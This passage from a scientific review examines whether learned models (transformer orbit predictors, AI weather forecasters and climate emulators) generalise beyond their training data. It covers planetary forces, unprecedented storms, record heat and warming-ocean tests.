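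The same ensemble's disagreement can also be informative about its error in one setting and useless in another. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), five copies of a world model predicted the results of actions. Their disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the size of the error when the actions came from the kind of behaviour the models had learned from. For random actions, the correlation was 0.027, which is no evidence of a relation.

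Some ensembles do give warning when their errors grow. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) tested an ensemble that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in a simulated warming climate. Disagreement between the members reliably signalled the growth in error as the temperatures, winds and ocean heat in the inputs moved away from their old distribution. Each member's estimate of its own uncertainty became less reliable over the same period.

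## Planetary orbits: accurate paths, wrong forces

Planetary motion is a convenient test of whether a model that predicts well can also answer new questions, because physicists know the law behind the data. For a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r, Newton's law gives the gravitational force between them as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets and then tested whether it could work out the forces on them.

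### From paths to forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. The stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the Sun, and the orbits ranged from smaller than Mercury's to larger than Neptune's. No planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, spaced either a week or six months apart.

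The network was a transformer with 109 million weights, the design behind most language models. Vafa and colleagues trained it much like a language model, but on positions instead of words. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network learned to predict the next bin from the sequence so far.

The model's R² was above 0.9999 on planetary systems that were not in its training data. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts every planet will stay where it is, and at 100 steps ahead it was still about a thousand times smaller.

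Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the correct force vector at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the others poorly. The task was easier than it sounds, because they had scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. On a nearly circular orbit, the right answer is therefore close to an arrow of length 1 pointing at the Sun. For the Earth, the correct length varies by only about 7% over a year.

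They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search could combine m₁, m₂ and r by addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. On five random samples of the network's predictions, it returned five different formulas, three of which appear below (∝ means "is proportional to").

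| Forces from | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁ · m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, so they give a planet the same force at every point of its orbit. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true positions, velocities and masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

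Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the samples were random draws from one test set and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula describes those predictions well, so the search returns whichever one happens to fit the sample. The predictions are still far from Newton's law, which the search found easily in the control.

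The control also had an advantage. The strength of the force depends on the masses of both the star and the planet, but a light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so the path reveals only the star's mass and not the planet's. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses that circle a common centre, where the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses. The formula from that network, F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), was also wrong.

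### The inductive bias probe

Fine-tuning on forces tests one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues generalised the idea into an "inductive bias probe". The probe starts with a candidate law, which assigns a state to every input. For a planet and its star, the state consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. The researchers invented many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each task and compared the copies' answers on new inputs. They checked whether the network extrapolates as a model that used the state would. They did this rather than score accuracy because many functions of the state can fit a small dataset.

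When the answers are 0 or 1, the probe yields two scores. The same-state score measures how often the copies give the same answer to two inputs that share a state. The different-state score measures how often they give different answers to two inputs that don't. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 means a perfect one. A network needs to do well on both, because a network that always gives the same answer gets a perfect same-state score.

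The orbit test, in which states and answers are continuous, used 100 tasks of 100 examples each and compared the network with a reference model that had the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

They also tried two problems with discrete states. In the lattice problem, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and its state is its position. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The table shows results for the transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Of the five designs tested on the lattice, the transformer did worst and the LSTM did best. The last row shows a transformer that started fine-tuning from random weights.

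| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On their original task, all five designs gave a legal move as their top prediction every time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped such boards together. In line with this, the transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The network seems to have kept mainly the information required to predict a legal move, which is less than the whole board.

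However, there are reasons to doubt how much the scores measure. In Othello, the untrained transformer did at least as well as the trained one on both scores. Yet training clearly helped with new tasks about the board. In one, which was to tell which colour had more tiles, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores do better on three such tasks, with correlations of up to 0.96 between accuracy and a ratio that combines the two scores. But these are absolute values, and all three correlations are negative when calculated from the published scores, so the networks with a higher ratio were less accurate.

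The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. When the number of examples per task rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's same-state score in Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its different-state score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes the more basic objection that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. In its experiments, fine-tuning on narrow data erased quantities the network had encoded, such as speed and radius. Methods that leave the network unchanged can give more favourable results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

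Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune proprietary language models, so they gave three of them a version of the force task as a prompt. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions and ten force values from each of five systems, and had to fill in the remaining values. The models were not told that these values were forces. Most of the results were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that symbolic regression found F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude.

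None of these formulas contains the distance, but the test was weak. In the published example prompt, the planet covers only a small part of its orbit, and the true force changes by about 11%. A constant is then a fair approximation, and a search that favours short formulas can easily leave out the distance. All three models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

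### Continuing an ellipse

A network can predict paths this well without computing forces because the shape of an orbit is enough. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If the Sun is at the origin and the planet at (x, y), at a distance r = √(x² + y²), every point on the ellipse satisfies

r = p − u·x − v·y

for three constants p, u and v, which set its size, elongation and direction. The equation is linear in the constants, so three observed positions determine them. Kepler also found that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Two successive positions show how much area the line sweeps in one interval, and the next position is the point on the ellipse where it has swept the same area again.

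This calculation uses neither forces nor masses. Vafa and colleagues' simulator worked similarly, producing the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which converts elapsed time into a position on a known ellipse.

For an undisturbed planet and a fixed star, the ellipse and the law of force give the same path. Testing a network on held-out orbits of this kind therefore cannot show which of the two it relies on, so this is another case of underspecification. The two give different paths after an intervention, such as suddenly doubling the star's mass. If the planet was moving in a circle, a model that continues the old curve predicts the same circle. Under Newton's law, the planet falls inwards to a third of its original distance from the star, then swings back out.

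### Training a network towards forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the training set-up, starting with the bins. Before training, the network represents each bin by a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins have no more in common than distant ones, and it has to learn from examples which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used linear probing, which fits a linear formula, to try to recover the coordinates from the representations in Vafa and colleagues' trained network. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A network needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on 1/r².

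An obvious remedy is regression, in which the network receives and predicts the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this but found that classification into bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step, and the simulated planet often ended up in the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit the buildup by rounding each prediction to a permitted value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, regression predicted paths better than classification, whatever the size of the training set.

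Even so, when the network received the last 100 positions as input, linear probing recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the input to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The equation of motion suggests why the restriction works. For a short time step h, Newton's laws give approximately

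next position = 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + h² · (acceleration)

A network with two positions already has the first two terms, so it only has to learn the acceleration, the force per unit of mass. A network with 100 positions can fit the ellipse instead. Fitting the ellipse predicts paths more accurately over long periods, because an error in any one position matters less when there are many positions. A developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy on held-out paths would therefore pick the one that fits ellipses.

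Liu and colleagues worked on a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues because their stars all had the same mass, whereas the stars in the earlier work differed in mass by up to a factor of ten. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the next one, so the network would need at least three. Linear probing also shows only that the forces are present in the network's internal numbers. Liu and colleagues expect a network that computes forces to cope better with unfamiliar systems, but they call this speculation.

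Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already recovered the law of gravity from real data by building much more physics into the model. They used 30 years of data on the motions of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their model was a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and the interactions between them as links. Each body had a trainable number. For each link, a small neural network computed an interaction from the two bodies' trainable numbers and the displacement between them. The model applied this interaction to the two bodies in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the sum of the interactions on each body by that body's trainable number to get its acceleration. By Newton's second law, the trainable number corresponds to a mass and the interaction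 to a force.

Symbolic regression on the learned interaction returned Newton's formula. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the small neural network with this formula and estimated the masses again, which reduced their average error from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predicted paths drifted from the real ones after several months. The masses of bodies with little influence on the others remained uncertain, for the same reason that a light planet's mass can't be inferred from its path.

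### Where the fault lies

Using an expressive model does not by itself cause this failure. The network that came to encode forces was a transformer, like the one that failed, and Lemos and colleagues obtained Newton's law from an interaction learned by an ordinary neural network.

The probe probably overstates how complete the failure is. A network that predicts positions so accurately must hold precise information about them somewhere, perhaps in a form that linear probing misses and that a little fine-tuning can't use or even destroys. The poor force vectors for our own solar system are harder to explain this way, since the correct vectors depend only on position and the control got them right from equally few examples. For a user, it makes little difference whether the network lacks the physics or loses it in fine-tuning, because either way it returns a wrong force with no estimate of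 its uncertainty.

The training set-up is therefore mostly at fault. The data contained only undisturbed orbits, the bins hid which positions were close together, and the long input favoured fitting curves. Liu and colleagues changed the last two without building in anything about gravity, and the network learned forces. But they limited the input to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and they could confirm the result because they knew which forces to look for. Researchers studying a system with unknown laws would have neither advantage, and accuracy on held-out paths would lead them to prefer a model that fits ellipses.

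## Weather forecasts of storms and records absent from training

Learned weather models, like the orbit network, learn to predict the next states in a sequence. But the atmosphere is chaotic, and the storms that matter most to forecasters are the rarest in the data. The models' forecasts can be compared with physics-based forecasts of the same weather.

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it by combining observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, about 28 km at the equator. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, often six, from its state at one time. For a longer forecast, it takes its own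 output as the next input, so a five-day forecast needs 20 six-hour steps.

A physics-based model also advances in steps, but it computes each one from equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. It must approximate anything smaller than its grid cells, and those approximations can fail in unusual weather. The equations themselves still hold for a storm of any strength, while a learned model relies only on its training examples. Learned models, however, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster and are often more accurate on average.

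### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues deliberately created a gap in the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes little computing power to train, and measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. A control set of the same size kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set, each starting from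 different random weights.

The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, which the researchers defined as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states, for a total of 255 forecasts per storm and starting time for each training set.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Networks trained on the full data or the control set reproduced this about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had the pressure fall below 970 hPa. Networks trained without strong cyclones always forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

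The other storms followed the same pattern. The networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day, until the real storm approached 988 hPa. After that, the storms they forecast strengthened much more slowly, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

The usual scores did not reveal any of this. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones about as well as networks trained with them. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If the squared error at those points rose to ten times the level elsewhere, the global root mean square error would increase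 by only about 2%.

The control networks did well, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. A lack of physical consistency can't explain it either. In a real cyclone, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre nearly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces on the circling air. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance about equally whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Forcing a network to respect the balance might therefore not help it forecast unprecedented storms.

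The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had left in winter storms outside the tropics, which often fall that low. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing moisture, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The networks did not apply what they had learned from winter storms to tropical cyclones.

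The networks did transfer some learning between oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific, or only the North Atlantic, the networks forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in that ocean, and many forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The researchers found this transfer somewhat surprising, because location is implicit in the inputs, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

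The experiment covers one model and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other models to fail in the same way, because those models learn by the same principle, but they call this speculation.

### The Dubai storm and learning from other regions

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how two learned models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi, forecast the storm.

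| Source | Peak rain around Dubai in 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the training data | 33 mm |
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast's forecast went far beyond the local record, which seems to be the ability FourCastNet lacked. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could do this. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms in the same region and extends the pattern to stronger ones. In translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. They attribute GraphCast's success to translocation for three reasons.

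The researchers first searched the training data for similar storms elsewhere. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, the ordinary kind of storm outside the tropics, which carried an unusual amount of moisture north. After excluding tropical cyclones, they found many winter storms of this kind between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more. The amount of moisture carried was also unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere.

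They then calculated how much a small change in each input, anywhere in the world, would alter GraphCast's forecast of rain in Dubai six hours later. Nearby inputs mattered most, but inputs as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific also had an effect. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the network could learn from distant storms in training. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the calculation shows that distant weather affects the forecast but doesn't show that distant storms shaped the weights. GraphCast also applies the same learned functions at every point of its grid, which would allow translocation even if each forecast used only local inputs.

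The third argument is a direct test of extrapolation. Sun and colleagues examined GraphCast's forecasts of the five wettest storms of the same kind from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though the training data included a storm in the same hemisphere with 126 mm. Because GraphCast fell this far short within its training range, it is unlikely to have reached 55 mm in Dubai by extrapolating from weaker local storms.

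Smoothing may cause much of that shortfall, and it could also hide some ability to extrapolate. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, and a squared-error loss counts a slightly misplaced sharp peak as two errors, one where the peak is missing and one where it shouldn't be. FuXi's forecasts fit this explanation. Its five-day forecast was much smoother than its one-day forecast, and only the smoother one stayed below the old record, even though the storm was equally rare in both cases.

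A conclusive test would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions, as Sun and colleagues did in their cyclone experiment with FourCastNet and the two oceans. They considered this too much computation, so the evidence for translocation in Dubai comes partly from the cyclone experiment.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested many events instead of a single storm. They defined a heat record separately for each grid cell s and calendar month m, as the highest temperature x in the training years 1979–2017:

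r(s, m) = max of x(s, t) over all training times t in month m

One study compared the deep learning models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. An observation in a test year counts as a heat record if it exceeds the previous record, and cold and wind records are defined similarly. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring grid cells.

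Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models forecast wind better at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

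The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an observation broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near its old extreme. The error of HRES grew only mildly with the margin for heat and wind records and hardly changed for cold records.

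This is surprising if models can learn from other regions, because a record high for Siberia in May would be ordinary in many other places. But part of the pattern would appear even in a perfect forecast. All three models give a single forecast, and a model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that such a forecast must fall short on days selected because they turned out extreme.

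A small calculation shows how. Suppose the temperature is x = m + e, where m is the part that a forecaster can foresee and e is an unpredictable remainder that averages zero. The best forecast is then m. If both parts are normally distributed, with variances V_m and V_e, and the long-term average is μ, the forecast on days with temperature x falls short on average by

V_e / (V_m + V_e) · (x − μ)

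With variances of 9 and 1, the shortfall is a tenth of the distance from the average, so it is 0.8 degrees on a day 8 degrees above average and 1.2 degrees on a day 12 degrees above. The error grows in proportion to that distance even though nothing limits what the model can predict.

This calculation doesn't explain why HRES did better. A single physics-based run that predicts m equally well and adds its own random remainder would fall short by the same amount on average, because its remainder is unrelated to the real one. One possible reason is that HRES forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times, which helps when only days with records are scored. Because of this problem, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. HRES still did better, and it also had fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught.

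The choice of reference data may also affect the results. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting states. They repeated the test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather scored against the same data as HRES, and the ranking did not change. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who re-examined single forecasts for 2020, found that changing only the reference can reverse the ranking of models. The true size of HRES's advantage is therefore uncertain.

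Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the findings a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Leonardo Olivetti, an outside researcher, noted in the same article that the three models belong to an older generation.

### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of forecasts and are trained to predict the whole range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same data, but two studies from October 2026 suggest otherwise.

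*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google DeepMind models, FGN and GenCast, with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on heat records from 2022 at lead times of up to five days. The last column of the table shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number that the forecast probabilities implied three days ahead, so 1 is ideal.

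| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Actual records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS-ENS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

Both learned models also beat the physics-based ensemble, with or without correction, on a score that penalises missed records and false alarms alike.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including FGN, against IFS-ENS on records broken by increasing margins. The learned ensembles forecast heat and cold records better at almost every margin and lead time. Their advantage on heat records grew with the margin, partly because IFS-ENS forecast large records too often when judged against ERA5. Their advantage on wind records shrank as margins and lead times grew.

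These results make it unlikely that the models are generally unable to forecast beyond local records. They don't establish how well the models forecast an event that is new everywhere. Both studies, like that of Zhang and colleagues, define a record by the history of a single place, so the models may have trained on similar heat elsewhere. The cyclone experiment removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data, but it tested only FourCastNet.

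The recent cyclone results are for models that trained on strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's actual location. GenCast scored better than IFS-ENS for 68% of the 2021–2023 storms that had enough matching forecasts. Of the 41 such storms in 2025, GenCast scored better than IFS-ENS for 78%, and FGN scored better than IFS-ENS for about 90%.

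The storms simulated by FGN and GenCast had peak winds that were too weak, except at long lead times, when many storms had faded. The models did preserve the relation between wind and pressure, so the simulated storms were similar in structure to real ones. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Part of the weakness in wind probably comes from ERA5, which itself understates the winds in cyclones. The developers had trained both models further on more detailed ECMWF data, but the models' wind speeds stayed closer to those in ERA5.

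Learned models can also forecast intensity well. In the 2025 Atlantic season, which had three Category 5 hurricanes, Google DeepMind's hurricane model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official intensity forecast at most lead times, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

### Whether the forecasts showed doubt

FourCastNet returns a single forecast, but Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts for each storm and starting time, which amount to an ensemble. All five networks they used had been trained without strong cyclones, and the forecasts agreed on the wrong answer. None reached the lowest observed pressures. A few did reach 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable, and they later broke down. The researchers write that the model gave "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

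Ensembles trained to represent uncertainty do better, but their spread around cyclones is still too small. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the reference wind among the winds forecast by the ensemble members. With 49 members, the reference has 50 possible ranks, and in a calibrated ensemble it takes each one 2% of the time. For FGN and GenCast in 2025, the reference wind fell outside the ensemble's range too often, especially by being stronger than every member's. This held for the maximum winds over the whole forecast and for intermediate lead times. The members of IFS-ENS, by contrast, were too spread out.

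Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied how the forecasts in an ensemble diverge. In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow extremely fast because disturbances in small, short-lived motions spread to larger ones. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In a physics-based weather model, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in typical learned models they grew at the same modest rate as large ones.

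The difference matters most when the starting states are nearly identical. If errors of every size doubled every two days, making the starting state a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days of useful forecast, since ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. With the butterfly effect, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each further improvement adds less. A learned ensemble with very small initial differences can therefore look more certain than the atmosphere allows. With larger initial differences, learned and physics-based ensembles spread at similar rates.

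Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing effect to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. They demonstrated this on Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same architecture and loss function on versions of the data that differed in completeness. The network trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast well, but small errors grew too slowly. When the training data included all the variables at every time step, small errors grew rapidly, as they should, but the forecast error was about seven times larger.

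Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off between accuracy and realistic error growth. It has separate versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the versions with shorter steps, small errors grew more like they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for less time, 2.0 days at the 1-hour step compared with 9.3 at the 24-hour step. Choosing models by average accuracy therefore tends to favor those in which small errors grow too slowly.

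Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing butterfly effect contributes to the failures on unprecedented storms or to poor calibration. GenCast also lacks the effect, yet its probabilities for record heat were close to the actual frequencies, so a model can be well calibrated without it, at least for heat. GenCast draws each forecast at random from a learned range of outcomes, so the spread of its forecasts doesn't depend only on the growth of small initial errors.

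## Climate emulators asked about a warmer ocean

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days. Researchers also use learned models of the atmosphere to simulate decades of climate, often under conditions that have not occurred yet. These climate emulators typically take sea surface temperature and sea ice extent as inputs and simulate temperature, winds, humidity and rain in the atmosphere above. They need up to a thousand times less computation than physics-based climate models, so scientists could use them to explore many possible futures, provided that the emulators still respond correctly when their inputs leave the historical range.

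### The AIMIP comparison

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gave eight emulators from six groups the same task, based on a 1989 test for physics-based models. The groups were to train their emulators only on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2014. Each emulator then simulated the atmosphere continuously from October 1978 to December 2024, with observed monthly sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The test period was 2015 to 2024. One entry, DLESyM, had trained on data up to June 2016, which included the first year and a half of the test period.

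Sea temperatures don't determine the weather on a particular day, so Henn and colleagues compared long-term averages, trends and variability. Their benchmark was GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. Most of the emulators had smaller biases than GFDL-CM4, meaning their long-term averages were closer to ERA5's. The best ones had roughly half GFDL-CM4's error in quantities such as air temperature near the surface (Henn 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). The comparison favours the emulators somewhat, because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 wasn't tuned to match it. But most of them also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better than GFDL-CM4 did.

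The emulators differed more on warming. The world kept warming after 2014, so the held-out test decade also brought a mild change of conditions. Five emulators followed the extra warming fairly well, but three warmed too little. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, by Ian Baxter and colleagues, reports that those three underestimated the decade's average land temperature by 0.85 to 1.1 degrees. One of them, cBottle-1.3, had warmed at about the right rate in the training years but then drifted back towards its long-term average.

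### Four degrees warmer

The organisers then asked for the same simulation with the ocean 2 degrees warmer everywhere, and again with it 4 degrees warmer. No observations exist for such a world, so the results can only be compared with the predictions of physics-based models. For the 4-degree test, Henn and colleagues had a run of one such model, GFDL-CM4, for comparison. In that run, the air warms by about 4 degrees over the sea and by more over land.

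Other physics-based models also show the extra warming over land, and scientists understand the reason well. Winds high in the atmosphere even out temperature differences, so the upper air warms by similar amounts over land and sea. Moist air gains heat as it rises because its water vapour condenses, and warmer air carries more vapour. The upper air over the ocean therefore warms more than the surface below it. Drier air over land gains less heat from condensation, so the land surface has to warm more to match the same warming higher up. The exact amount is uncertain, but a prediction that the land cools is almost certainly wrong.

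| Emulator | Developer | Extra warming in 2015–2024 | Air over land when the ocean is 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Google | Followed well | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Followed well | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | Followed well | Warms, but without the extra warming over land |
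| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Too weak | Cools |

(The eighth entry, NeuralGCM, is the same simulation as NeuralGCM-HRD in less detail.)

The three emulators that cooled the land were the same three that fell short in the test decade, so the held-out data gave some warning, but only a weak one. A simulation that runs a degree too cold gives little reason to expect that warming the ocean further will cool the land. The two ArchesWeather models passed the test decade and still missed the extra warming over land.

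DLESyM's good result is less impressive than it looks, because the model received a warmer land surface as an input. Sea temperature has no value on land, so each emulator must handle the gaps somehow. DLESyM fills them by interpolating between the nearest coasts, and the organisers added 4 degrees to the filled-in values too. A separate input, however, makes the model less likely to rely on those values.

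Henn and colleagues found that the treatment of these gaps doesn't explain the failures by itself. cBottle and ArchesWeather fill the gaps with constant values that stay the same in the warmer runs, yet the land cooled in one and warmed in the other. ACE2.1-ERA5 needs no filling, and its land also cooled.

### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The organisers left carbon dioxide out of the inputs because an emulator can use its steady rise to identify the year. In 1997, for example, the concentration was about 363 parts per million, and a major El Niño began that year. An emulator that links that concentration to El Niño fits the record better, but the link is useless for predicting any other period.

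Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs does not remove the ambiguity in the T = aS + bC example. An emulator given both sea temperature and carbon dioxide can divide the warming wrongly between them, and one given only sea temperature can attribute effects of carbon dioxide to the ocean.

Baxter and colleagues demonstrated the first error in ACE2-ERA5, an earlier relative of the AIMIP entry that, unlike that entry, takes carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, and 37 times with the same sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. The warming over land disappeared when carbon dioxide was fixed.

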